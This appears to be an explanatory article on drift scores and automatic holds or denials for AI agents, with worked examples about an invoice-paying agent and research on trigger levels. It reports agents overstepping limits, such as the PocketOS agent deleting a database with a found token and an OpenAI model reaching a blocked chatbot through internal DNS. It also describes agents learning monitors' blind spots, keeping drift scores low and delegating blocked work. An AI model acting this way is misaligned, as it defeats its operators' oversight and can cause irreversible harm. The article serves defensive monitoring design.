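# Automatic holds and denials for drifting AI agents, and how they are cleared

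## AI agents, drift and the gate before each action

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, together with the program that runs those calls. Companies use agents to pay invoices, answer customers and maintain software, and some agents run for long stretches without a person watching each step. Some supervising systems compute a drift score, which measures how far an agent's recent behaviour is from a record of accepted behaviour. When the score rises above a set level, the system holds or denies every action the agent attempts until the score falls well below that level or a person lifts the restriction. Most published work on these rules is in preprints from 2025 and 2026, and most of the tests ran in simulation.

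### The agent and the gate

In an agent that handles a company's bills, a program sends the language model the task, the history so far and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments, such as "schedule payment" with a vendor, an amount and a date. The program reads the request, runs the payment software and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the resulting chain of steps the execution path and notes that it isn't fixed in advance, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths.

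An instruction such as "never change a vendor's bank details without approval" enters this loop as more text for the model. It makes the forbidden request less likely, but the model may still produce it, perhaps because an invoice contained text that looked like a newer instruction. Nothing in the loop would then keep the program from running the request. A gate is software outside the model that checks every proposed tool call against its rules before the call runs, and either lets it through or stops it. Text in the model's input can't change those rules.

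Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, compare this with two other common controls. Access permissions block actions but usually ignore what the agent did earlier, so an agent allowed to read a database and send email can send the database to a stranger. The other control is checks inside the agent's own code, which an agent that can write code can in principle bypass.

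*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a working example called ContrAgent. When a contract fixes the agent's next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent to take that action and enforces the contract with a monitor that rejects any other proposal. A looser contract, such as one that requires a confirmation after each refund, stays pending until the agent sends the confirmation, and fails if the session ends without one.

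A gate's decision takes effect only if the host program obeys it, as Gupta (2026) notes in *ToolContractGate*. The evaluator Gupta built returns a block, a review or a warning for a risky call. On 45 synthetic cases, it flagged all 35 unsafe ones (29 blocks, 3 reviews and 3 warnings) and blocked none of the 10 safe ones. In that paper, "drift" means a change in a tool's specification, not in an agent's behaviour.

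### What counts as drift

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) defines agent drift as the progressive degradation of an agent's behaviour, decision quality and coordination with other agents over long interactions. One of Rath's examples is a compliance agent that starts to store intermediate results in its chat history instead of the memory tool provided, although nobody has changed its settings. For a gate, it is more useful to define drift slightly more narrowly, as a shift in the agent's pattern of actions away from its baseline, whether or not the results get worse.

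The baseline is the record of an agent's accepted behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a finance department reviewed and accepted a period in which 60% of an accounts-payable agent's actions were reading invoices, 25% looking up vendors, 14% scheduling payments and 1% changing a vendor's bank details. Those four shares are the agent's baseline.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) takes the baseline from a reference session in which the agent complied with its rules. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow, which is quick but gives a small sample. If 1% of the accounts-payable agent's actions are changes of bank details, and actions are independent, a sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing none. The baseline would then record a rate of zero for the rarest and most dangerous action, and the first routine change of bank details would look like something new. There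 is also no guarantee that the first 20 actions were good ones.

Suppose the gate allows any payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file. In a typical stretch of 100 actions, the agent schedules 14 payments. Over some weeks, it starts to pay without looking up the vendor first and to accept large invoices that a supplier has split into small ones. A later stretch of 100 actions contains 50 invoice readings, 10 vendor look-ups, 39 payments and 1 change of bank details. At $4,000 each, the payments total $156,000, up from $56,000. The gate allowed all 39 because each was under the limit and went to a vendor on file. It checks one call at a time, so it cannot detect the change in the proportions of actions that signals trouble.

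*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) states as a theorem that drift can grow arbitrarily large without ever triggering a check for forbidden actions. Its simulation ran for 300 steps with six kinds of action, from safe reads to risky delegation, and compared the first 50 steps with the last 50. The rule check found no difference between them. This outcome was very likely because none of the six actions was on the forbidden list. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

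An operator could write a rule for split invoices, such as a daily cap on payments to any one vendor. Kaptein and colleagues favour rules of this type, which evaluate a proposed action in light of what the agent has already done. A drift score is meant for patterns that nobody anticipated, and rules are probably better for the rest.

A forbidden action is not necessarily a sign of drift. If the accounts-payable agent tries to pay a firm on a sanctions list, the gate can refuse the payment on the agent's first day, without a baseline, even if the agent's mix of actions is normal at the time.

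A fall in the model's accuracy is a separate problem. A model that starts misreading the amounts on scanned invoices may pay the wrong sums while its mix of actions stays the same. Operators of conventional machine-learning systems check for this by tracking the model's performance and watching for shifts in the incoming data. Rath considers these methods a poor fit for agents, because the right answer is often not known and an agent's behaviour has many dimensions.

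A legitimate change of task is the hardest case to distinguish from drift. Suppose the company buys a competitor, and the finance department tells the agent to enter bank details for 200 new vendors. Changes to bank details rise from 1% of the agent's actions to perhaps a third, and the score jumps as it would in a fraud, because counts of actions don't show who gave the order. To tell the two apart, the gate needs a record of the new assignment, or a person who knows about it has to step in.

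### How common drift is

Nobody has good figures for how often agents drift in real use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, classifies 56 of its 695 cases as accumulated behavioural drift. One of them is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose users steered it into racist and antisemitic replies within sixteen hours of its release. Tay is a weak precedent for an agent that moves money, and the taxonomy links only 13 of the 56 cases to systems that adapt and act on accumulated context across repeated exchanges and tasks.

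*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related question, whether an agent stays within its authorised limits on data, tools, scope and time over several tool calls. Each model ran the tasks four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in roughly 83–86% of runs, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. However, the paper measures whether agents cross a stated limit within a task, not whether they depart from a baseline over weeks.

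Rath's numbers are the most dramatic. Across 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifted ones. But Rath modelled the agents' behaviour and generated the labels for correct answers, so the figures reflect the simulation's assumptions at least as much as the behaviour of any deployed agent. The finding that drifted systems need about three times as many human interventions is also partly circular, because the index that sorts systems into stable and drifted includes the intervention rate.

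### The bare rule

Before each action, the gate reads the agent's current drift score, which compares the mix of recent actions with the baseline. For the accounts-payable agent, the trigger level is 0.07. Up to that level, only the ordinary checks apply. Above it, the gate holds or denies every later action. A held action is suspended until someone or something decides on it. If the gate denies an action, it tells the agent. The holds or denials continue even if the score falls back to 0.069, because the agent's clearing level is 0.03.

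The restriction covers reading an invoice as well as paying one, although reading makes up 60% of accepted behaviour and does no harm by itself. One argument for this is that the gate has already approved the actions that pushed the score past 0.07, so more checks of the same kind would provide little assurance. Kaptein and colleagues' point about sequences also applies, since a harmless read can be the first half of a harmful pair. The drawback is that the restriction stops an agent in the middle of proper work just as completely as one that has gone wrong.

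### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Leib (2026) covered the incident for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds. He said the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for trying out changes) when it met a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

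According to Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, Crane said that the agent found the access token it needed for the deletion in an unrelated file, and that the token was meant only for adding and removing web domains. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, while the same deletion from its web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Its chief executive told ABC News that the company recovered the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane.

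PocketOS had written instructions in place. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's complaint that Cursor's safeguards and the safety rules in PocketOS's project settings had "failed simultaneously". This is the weakness of instructions described earlier, but here it affected a whole business.

Nine seconds is too short for a person to read an alert, understand it and intervene, so the block on such a call has to be automatic. A drift score would not have helped, because Rath's index covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift only when three windows in a row fall below its threshold, whereas a single call deleted the database. Tuning the window would not help either, since one deletion among 100 actions shifts the mix by only one percentage point. For the accounts-payable agent, one fraudulent change of bank details in 100 actions would match the baseline exactly, because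 such changes already make up 1% of it.

An irreversible action therefore needs a separate rule that holds the call at the first attempt, whatever the drift score. The drift rule is for damage that builds up slowly over dozens of payments. Both rules work only if the gate covers every route an agent can take. PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found on disk, and a gate that covered only the agent's official tools would have missed it.

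*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) suggests that few organisations automatically block an AI agent's action when it exceeds the agent's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. When asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, 11% said they automatically block the action, 38% said the action requires human approval and 24% said they require a log entry. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

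The question was about scope, which is broader than drift. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one for a quote. The 11% may also understate how many organisations can stop an agent in time, because requiring approval works as an automatic hold if the action waits for the answer. A log entry doesn't stop an action, so at PocketOS it would have recorded the deletion without preventing it.

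## How a drift score is computed and its trigger level set

The accounts-payable agent's drift score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the mix of actions in its last 100 actions is from the mix in its baseline. The divergence is zero when the two mixes are identical and, in bits, reaches 1 when they have no kind of action in common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and *From Admission to Invariants* use this divergence in their scores, as does *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run.

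### A worked score

Call the recent mix P, the baseline Q and the average of the two M. The divergence measures how far P and Q each lie from M and takes the average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p, q and m are the shares of one kind of action in the three mixes, and the sums run over all kinds. Suppose 40% of the agent's recent actions are reading invoices, 20% looking up vendors, 25% scheduling payments and 15% changing bank details. For bank details, the two terms are ½ × 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.08) and ½ × 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.08), which add up to 0.053.

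| Action | Baseline | Recent | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.015 |
| Look up vendor | 25% | 20% | 22.5% | 0.002 |
| Schedule payment | 14% | 25% | 19.5% | 0.011 |
| Change bank details | 1% | 15% | 8% | 0.053 |
| Total | | | | 0.081 |

The total is above the trigger level of 0.07, so the gate restricts the agent. Changes of bank details account for about two-thirds of the score, although their share of actions moved by only 14 percentage points, against 20 for invoice reading. This is because their share rose fifteen-fold, from 1% to 15%, and the formula gives such rises a lot of weight. That suits a gate, because rare actions are often the dangerous ones, but it also makes the score depend heavily on how well the baseline records them.

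The invoice-splitting described earlier, with 39 payments in 100 actions instead of 14, scores 0.072. With one fewer payment and one more invoice reading, it would score 0.068 and would not trigger the gate. Any trigger level will separate some stretches of work that, like these two, have no important difference between them.

A trigger level also means little without the exact formula. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the 0.081 in the table becomes 0.056, which is below 0.07. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which would turn 0.081 into 0.28. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the recent mix directly with the baseline instead of with the average of the two, and gives 0.50 on the same shares. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it becomes infinite if the agent takes an action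 that is absent from the baseline, which could easily happen with a baseline of 20 actions.

None of these measures shows whether a change is for the worse. Suppose the finance department freezes all payments for a few days and the agent reads invoices instead. Its mix becomes 74% reading, 25% look-ups, no payments and 1% bank details, and its score is 0.075, which is higher than the score for splitting invoices.

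### Scores with more than one ingredient

Adding a measure of rule-breaking is one way to give the score a direction. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses a score equal to 0.6 times a compliance term plus 0.4 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The compliance term is the weighted share of the agent's rules that it is breaking, so breaking one of ten equally weighted rules adds 0.06 to the score.

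The weights affect how much divergence is needed to reach the trigger level. If the accounts-payable agent broke no rules, the shift in the table would score only 0.4 × 0.081, or 0.032, and reaching a trigger level of 0.07 would take a divergence of 0.175. An operator who switches from the plain divergence to the composite score but keeps the old trigger level more than halves the gate's sensitivity to changes in the mix.

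*From Admission to Invariants* combines three measures into a drift score. It gives a weight of 0.40 to the divergence between tool mixes, 0.35 to the average riskiness of the agent's actions, and 0.25 to the change in delegation depth. Delegation depth is the number of hand-offs from one agent to another before an action runs. The operator assigns the risk values in advance. In the paper's simulation, they range from 0.10 for a safe read to 0.90 for risky delegation.

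The risk term measures the level of risk rather than a change in it, so it is above zero even for an agent that does exactly what its operator accepted. During one stretch of accepted behaviour in the simulation, risk averaged 0.248 and this term alone added about 0.087 to the score, so a trigger level of 0.07 would have stopped the agent at once. The paper uses a trigger level of 0.20 for most of its tests and leaves learning the weights from human feedback to future work.

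### How long the window should be

The last 100 actions are a sample, so their mix differs a little from the baseline even if the agent hasn't changed. With four kinds of action and a window of n actions, an unchanged agent's average score is roughly 3/(8n ln 2) bits, if actions are independent and the baseline shares are exact. This gives about 0.01 bits for a window of 50 actions, 0.005 for 100 and 0.003 for 200.

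A single window, especially a short one, can score far above the average. In a window of 20 actions, the accounts-payable agent has about a 5% chance of scheduling no payments. The missing payments alone then add 0.07 to the score, and the other actions add a little more, so the gate would restrict an agent that had done nothing unusual. In a window of 50 actions, the chance of no payments is about 1 in 2,000.

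A longer window makes the score steadier but slower to react. If the agent switches overnight to the mix in the table, most of the window at first still consists of old, normal actions. Leaving chance variation aside, the score passes 0.07 only when about 91% of the window is new, which takes 46 actions with a window of 50 and 182 with a window of 200. By then the agent has changed bank details about 7 times with the shorter window and 27 times with the longer one.

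Smoothing has a similar drawback. *From Admission to Invariants* reduces jitter by making each new score 15% of the latest reading and 85% of the previous score. If the reading suddenly jumps, the smoothed score moves only a little over halfway to the new level in five updates. According to the paper, an abrupt change, such as one that follows a malicious instruction in the agent's input, may take longer to detect as a result.

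No single window suits every kind of damage. Marín and Chaudhary choose 300 transaction outcomes and 200 tool calls, which would fill slowly for an agent that takes 30 actions a day and quickly for one that takes thousands. For the accounts-payable agent, a sensible starting point is the number of payments the company could tolerate having to review or reverse, since that limits how long the window can be.

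### Fixed and rolling baselines

An operator can freeze the baseline or keep updating it. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends updating it, on the grounds that normal behaviour changes as an agent matures and a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. The page advises collecting two to four weeks of data first, then refreshing the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for an agent under active development and monthly or less often for a stable one.

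However, a rolling baseline also absorbs slow drift. Suppose that each week payments rise by one percentage point as a share of the accounts-payable agent's actions, and invoice reading falls by one. After 26 weeks, payments make up 40% of its actions, and the score against the original baseline is 0.073. But if the finance department replaces the baseline every four weeks with the previous four weeks' actions, the payment share in the latest week is never more than about six points from the baseline. The score stays around 0.005, the level that sampling noise alone produces in a window of 100 actions.

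*From Admission to Invariants* found this effect in a simulation that compared its own score, which uses a frozen baseline, with a rolling detector, which uses the agent's recent history as the reference. As the agent moved from safe tools to riskier ones, the rolling score climbed to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent had not gone back to its old behaviour. The paper predicts that the rolling score will eventually fall close to zero, but 300 steps are too few to show this. The rolling score still ended above the frozen-baseline score of 0.217, but the two use different formulas, so only the rolling score's decline is informative.

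A frozen baseline has to be good because any mistakes in it persist. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a process for financial institutions to certify baselines. The baseline must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases, and its records must not vary too widely. It needs at least 500 records for an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. People must also check at least 10% of the records and mark them as acceptable.

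Narayanan and Nagaraj treat any baseline as worthless once the provider releases a new version of the underlying language model. The institution then suspends the agent, discards the baseline and the window of recent behaviour, and builds a new baseline with a new trigger level. This is strict, but keeping the old data would mean comparing two different models and counting the difference between them as drift.

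For slower changes, a compromise is probably better than either extreme. The finance department could approve each update by hand and compare every proposed baseline with the original. That comparison would reveal a rise of one point a week, however often the department updates the baseline.

### A separate baseline for each goal

Wang and colleagues address the case of the 200 new vendors, in which a legitimate change of task looks like drift. Their drift indicator keeps a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals. An accounts-payable agent would have one baseline for processing invoices and another for registering vendors. While it was registering vendors, a third of its actions could change bank details without raising the score.

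Within each goal, the indicator applies the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the frequency and order of events, such as tool calls and changes of plan. For continuous quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be larger than those in another. The trigger levels adapt to how much the behaviour has varied. A new goal has no history, so the system uses a baseline from a similar goal if there is one, and otherwise starts with conservative levels.

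If announcing a new goal were enough to change the baseline, an agent could choose its own. Wang and colleagues therefore accept a new baseline only if the announced goal fits both the agent's behaviour and outside information, which for the 200 vendors would be the finance department's order. Each extra goal also divides the data further, so a rarely used goal may have a baseline of a few dozen actions and a noisy score.

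Their evaluation doesn't establish how useful the drift indicator is. It used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, and language models wrote the scenarios and logs and judged the results. The framework as a whole detected 99.81% of the violations, but it also checks permissions and forbidden sequences of actions, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the goal-specific baselines separate drift from a change of task.

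### Deriving the trigger level from accepted behaviour

If an unchanged agent's score varies by chance, an operator can work out how high it normally goes and set the trigger level above that. To do this, Marín and Chaudhary draw 5,000 simulated windows from the baseline, each the same size as the real window, and compute the divergence of each one. They set the trigger level at the score that only a chosen fraction of these windows exceed.

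The system monitors transaction outcomes and tool calls separately, and a high score on either triggers an alarm. Because this gives two chances of a false alarm, each is allowed half the overall false-alarm rate. For an overall rate of 1%, each trigger level is the score that only 0.5% of artificial windows exceed. The system's designers have not yet tested it empirically.

For the accounts-payable agent, with its window of 100 actions, this method would give a trigger level of roughly 0.02 bits. The finance department's 0.07 is more than three times as high. The gap leaves room for variation that random draws don't reproduce, such as the bunching of payments at the end of the month. It also means the gate won't respond to any real drift that scores between 0.02 and 0.07.

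### The matched bootstrap

The simulated windows must be the same size as the real ones, or the trigger level can be badly wrong, as Narayanan and Nagaraj show. They score an agent's stated reasoning rather than its mix of actions. A separate model converts each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The baseline is the average embedding of the accepted records. The drift score is one minus the cosine similarity between this baseline and the average embedding of the 100 most recent records, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction.

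An agent in the top tier has 500 baseline records. To set its trigger level, Narayanan and Nagaraj use a procedure called a matched bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 records at random from the baseline, allowing repeats, and average them. This average plays the part of the baseline.
2. Draw another 100 records from the same baseline in the same way and average them. This average plays the part of the recent window.
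3. Compute the drift score between the two averages. Every record came from accepted behaviour, so any distance between them is due to chance.
4. Repeat the process 1,000 times and set the trigger level at the score that only 5% of the results exceed.

A simpler method splits the 500 baseline records, which all contain accepted behaviour, into two halves of 250 and compares them. This understates the noise in the real comparison, which is between 500 records and 100, because an average of 100 records varies more than an average of 250. The noise, measured as variance, is proportional to one over the size of the first sample plus one over the size of the second. That is 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, for the real comparison.

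An unchanged agent's typical score is therefore about 50% higher than the split-half method assumes. Each embedding in the simulation has 128 numbers, and chance differences across that many numbers largely average out, so the scores of unchanged agents cluster tightly around the typical value. A 50% rise in that value moves almost the whole cluster above the trigger level. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that about 90% of unchanged top-tier agents exceeded a level meant to flag 5%.

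The error runs the other way for agents with small baselines:

| Risk tier | Baseline records | Noise between two halves | Noise in the real comparison | Trigger level from halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Too low |
| Middle | 200 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Too high |
| Lowest | 50 | 0.080 | 0.030 | Far too high |

In the lowest tier, the split-half method set the trigger level for one drifting agent at 0.126, compared with about 0.052 under the matched method. As a result, the agent's drift triggered only a mild warning, which in this scheme leads to human review rather than quarantine. Matching the sample sizes fixes both errors because the simulated scores are then as noisy as the real ones.

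Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the repaired method on only 17 simulated agents, with artificial embeddings and no language model. The ten unchanged agents scored 0.6 to 0.9 times their trigger levels, and the seven with injected drift scored 3.3 to 8.3 times theirs, so the method had no difficult cases to decide. The test doesn't show how the method would handle an agent at 1.2 or 2 times the level, where a real agent in slow decline would spend some time before its drift became obvious.

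Ten unchanged agents are also too few to confirm the false-alarm rate. The permitted rates were 5% in the top tier, 1% in the middle and 10% in the lowest. If the true rates matched these, the chance of seeing no false alarms among the ten would be about 55%, and it would still be considerable if the true rates were somewhat higher.

The arithmetic behind matching is sound regardless of the simulation's results, but it assumes that normal recent behaviour resembles random draws from the baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that real work may not. An accounts-payable agent might process 60 invoices from one supplier in a row, and 100 actions that include such a run vary less than 100 drawn at random. The real scores would then be noisier than the bootstrap predicts, and the agent would exceed the trigger level more than 5% of the time. They suggest drawing blocks of consecutive records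 instead of single records to preserve some of this bunching, but leave this to future work. Even if the false-alarm rate were 5%, it would apply to each window, so false alarms would accumulate over a long deployment.

### One trigger level for six models

An operator with a well-tested trigger level for one model may want to use it for another. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) ran six open language models with the same trigger level of 0.20, using the score from Fernandez's earlier paper, *From Admission to Invariants*. Each model had three runs, each with 50 steps to establish the baseline, then 500 steps in which the instructions put growing pressure on the model to change its choice of tools.

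| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average step at which the score passed 0.20 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 | 151 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.0 | 264 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 157 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 | 154 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0 | 160 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss | 20.0 | Not within 500 steps | 0.07 |

Repeated runs of the same model varied little, with standard deviations of about five steps or less. Differences between models were much larger. Gemma 4 took about 1.7 times as long as most of the others to reach the trigger level, and gpt-oss never came close to it. Model size doesn't explain these differences, since Gemma 4 took longer than three models with nearly twice as many parameters.

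Fernandez also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.2 to 0.8. The average crossing time moved by only 2 steps for Llama 3.2 and 5 steps for Mistral, but for Gemma 4 it ranged from 239 to 290 steps. Fernandez treats this part as exploratory because it had three runs per combination of model and temperature, and estimates that a proper study would need at least ten.

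The table's results come from putting artificial pressure on six models small enough to run on local hardware, so they don't show how much each model drifts in ordinary work. Crossing times also depend on how fast the pressure builds. When the tool-shift simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* ran for 1,000 steps instead of 300, its score passed 0.20 at step 794 instead of step 256, probably because the same shift unfolded more slowly.

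In the experiment, the same trigger level gave very different amounts of warning with different models. An operator who had set it for Llama 3.2, expecting an alarm after about 150 steps of this kind of pressure, would have waited another 110 steps with Gemma 4 and might have waited indefinitely with gpt-oss. Fernandez gives three possible reasons for the absence of an alarm with gpt-oss: it may resist this particular pressure, drift too slowly for a 500-step test, or choose tools differently from the other models. The absence of an alarm is correct if gpt-oss resists the pressure, but if it is only drifting slowly, the alarm would come later. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

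Fernandez rightly concludes that operators should measure the crossing time for each deployment. But crossing time describes only behaviour under pressure, so operators also need the model's scores during accepted work to set a trigger level. A model whose normal mix of actions varies a lot needs a higher trigger level than a steady one, even if both take 150 steps to drift.

### Changes that leave the score unchanged

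A drift score detects changes only in what it measures. The accounts-payable agent's score uses the shares of four kinds of action, so it ignores amounts, recipients and order. If the average payment rises from $2,000 to $4,900, the score stays at zero as long as payments remain 14% of actions. It also stays at zero if the agent starts looking up vendors after paying them, which defeats the purpose of the lookup.

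*From Admission to Invariants* simulated a gap of this kind. An agent kept roughly its usual mix of tools but passed work down longer chains of other agents, with delegation depth rising from 1 to 5. The composite score, which includes depth, reached 0.389. A detector based only on tool frequencies reached 0.201, and none of that came from the growing chains. Adding a measure closes the gap only for changes that someone thought to measure.

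Reasoning is harder to measure than actions. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. A score based on outcomes would stay flat. Their embedding of the stated reasoning might detect the change, but they warn that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A large shift in the reasoning is grounds for a review, but a stable score doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. An agent aware of the score might also keep it below the trigger level while still drifting.

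Despite these gaps, the score can detect drift that a check for forbidden actions cannot. *From Admission to Invariants* proves the check's limitation by comparing two sequences of actions, one that matches the behaviour the operator accepted and one that doesn't. Neither contains a forbidden action, so both pass. Any conclusion based only on the pass-or-fail result must be the same for both sequences, so it is wrong about one of them. Finer risk grades for individual actions don't help if the gate still turns them into a pass or a fail without consulting the baseline.

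In the simulation described earlier, safe reads and queries made up 72% of the first 50 steps and 26% of the last 50. The drift score was 0.154 for the first 50 steps and 0.217 for the last 50, just above the trigger level of 0.20. Even with such a large change in behaviour, the score would not have reached a trigger level of 0.22.

The proof assumes that the rules evaluate each action by itself. *From Admission to Invariants* claims that this is true of every practical enforcement system its author knows of. That claim is too strong, because a rule such as the daily cap on payments to one vendor depends on earlier actions.

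## What hold and deny do to the actions that follow

Whether the gate holds or denies an agent's actions matters most when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's last 100 actions match the baseline when it starts a month-end batch of 64 payments of $4,000 each. It has already read the invoices and looked up the vendors, so the batch is an unbroken run of payments. After the 32nd, payments make up about 42% of the window and the score is 0.0705. The gate then restricts the agent, which has scheduled $128,000 of payments and has $128,000 left to schedule.

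By then the payment software has sent 20 of the scheduled payments to the bank. The other 12 are in its queue, due to leave the next morning.

### Held payments

When the gate holds the 33rd payment, it stores the payment as the agent proposed it, with its vendor, amount and date. The program that runs the agent can wait for the decision, which pauses the model and the rest of the batch, or it can return a message such as "pending" and let the model continue. If the model continues, the gate soon has 32 payments to store instead of one, and perhaps some duplicates, because the model may treat "pending" as a failure and propose the same payment again. Waiting is better for a batch like this, since the gate would hold the remaining calls anyway.

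A held payment can be out of date by the time it is released. After two days, an employee may have paid the invoice by hand, the vendor may have changed banks, or the payment date may have passed. A released payment should therefore go through the ordinary checks again, with current data, before it runs. If the vendor's details or the invoice's status have changed, the reviewer should see the changes and decide again.

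Sometimes nobody decides whether to approve an action. At level 2 of the autonomy scale that Narayanan and Nagaraj use to rate agents' risk, an agent's actions run after a timeout unless a person intervenes, so silence counts as approval. Wang and colleagues give an example of the opposite rule, in which a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds, and without it the system may record a violation and escalate the case.

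When an agent is above its trigger level and the reviewer doesn't respond to a hold in time, the hold should become a denial. If silence counted as approval, payments would go out whenever the reviewer was away. The finance department should be notified of the denial, and the restriction on the agent should continue. The time allowed for review should depend on the action. A payment due on Friday can wait until Friday morning, while a 60-second limit would expire before most reviewers had opened the invoice.

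### Denied payments

A denial ends the request. Once the restriction is over, the agent has to propose the 33rd payment again from current data, so the payment can't go stale. But no queue contains the unpaid half of the batch. If the session ends before the program saves a list of those payments, an employee has to reconstruct it from the invoices and payment records.

The refusal reaches the model as text. The model may then repeat the call, report that the batch is finished, or try another route. An OpenAI research model tried another route on 20 September 2026, during a training exercise in which it was supposed to search without internet access. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, a web proxy blocked the model's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands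 of AI security* reports that the model then reached the chatbot through the training environment's internal DNS resolver, which translates domain names into network addresses. An accounts-payable agent that can't use the payment tool might similarly try the bank's website or pass the invoices to another agent.

An agent can also adapt more gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a different model, trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI warns that a model that works effectively over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around it. Detailed reasons for each denial would probably make this easier, but Wang and colleagues want restricted agents to receive clear feedback so that they don't fall into confusion loops.

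A reasonable message would tell the agent that the restriction covers all its actions, that retrying won't help and that it should report the task as unfinished. It would leave out the score, the trigger level and the actions that raised the score. For the payment batch, the gate could hold the 33rd payment for a reviewer to inspect and deny anything else the agent proposes.

### Rate limits, revoked credentials and kill switches

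Three other controls also stop or slow an agent, but they act at different points:

| Control | What happens to the 33rd payment | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The gate stores it for a decision | Nothing that has to pass the gate |
| Denial | The gate refuses it | Propose actions, which the gate also refuses |
| Rate limit | It runs when the quota allows | Everything, but more slowly |
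| Credential revocation | The payment software rejects it | Anything that needs no credential or uses a different one |
| Kill switch | The agent never proposes it, because its program has stopped | Nothing, although work it has handed over may continue |

A rate limit lifts with time, whatever the agent is doing, so it would delay a drifting agent but not stop it from finishing the batch. Revoking a credential also blocks calls that bypass the gate, if they use that credential. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, so revoking only the credentials its operator had given it would not have prevented the deletion.

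IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a kill switch as a way to shut an agent down before it can do more damage, but one that may also disrupt services that rely on the agent. The term can also refer to switches for whole models. A bill that two members of the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, put forward in July 2026 uses it in this sense. Under their AI Kill Switch Act, companies that build the most powerful models would have to keep a technical means of halting them.

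AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* lists stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials as a mistake, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions.

### How far the restriction reaches

"All subsequent actions" can mean all later actions that use a single tool, occur in one session, or are taken by one agent or a group of agents that depend on each other. If the gate blocks only the payment tool, the agent can't schedule the 33rd payment, but it can still change vendors' bank details. If the payment software looks up each vendor's account when it sends a payment, such a change could redirect the 12 payments in the queue.

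A restriction on the session ends when the session does. Many companies restart failed jobs automatically, and a new session might have no record of the first 32 payments. The agent could then pay the whole batch again, which would be worse than the interruption.

The restriction therefore has to follow the agent's identity through every restart. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises in IT Brew that each agent workload should have its own identity, so that an operator can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. The restriction also has to cover any subagents the agent has started. Wang and colleagues would revoke the subagents' permissions too, because a restricted agent could otherwise delegate the payments it can't make.

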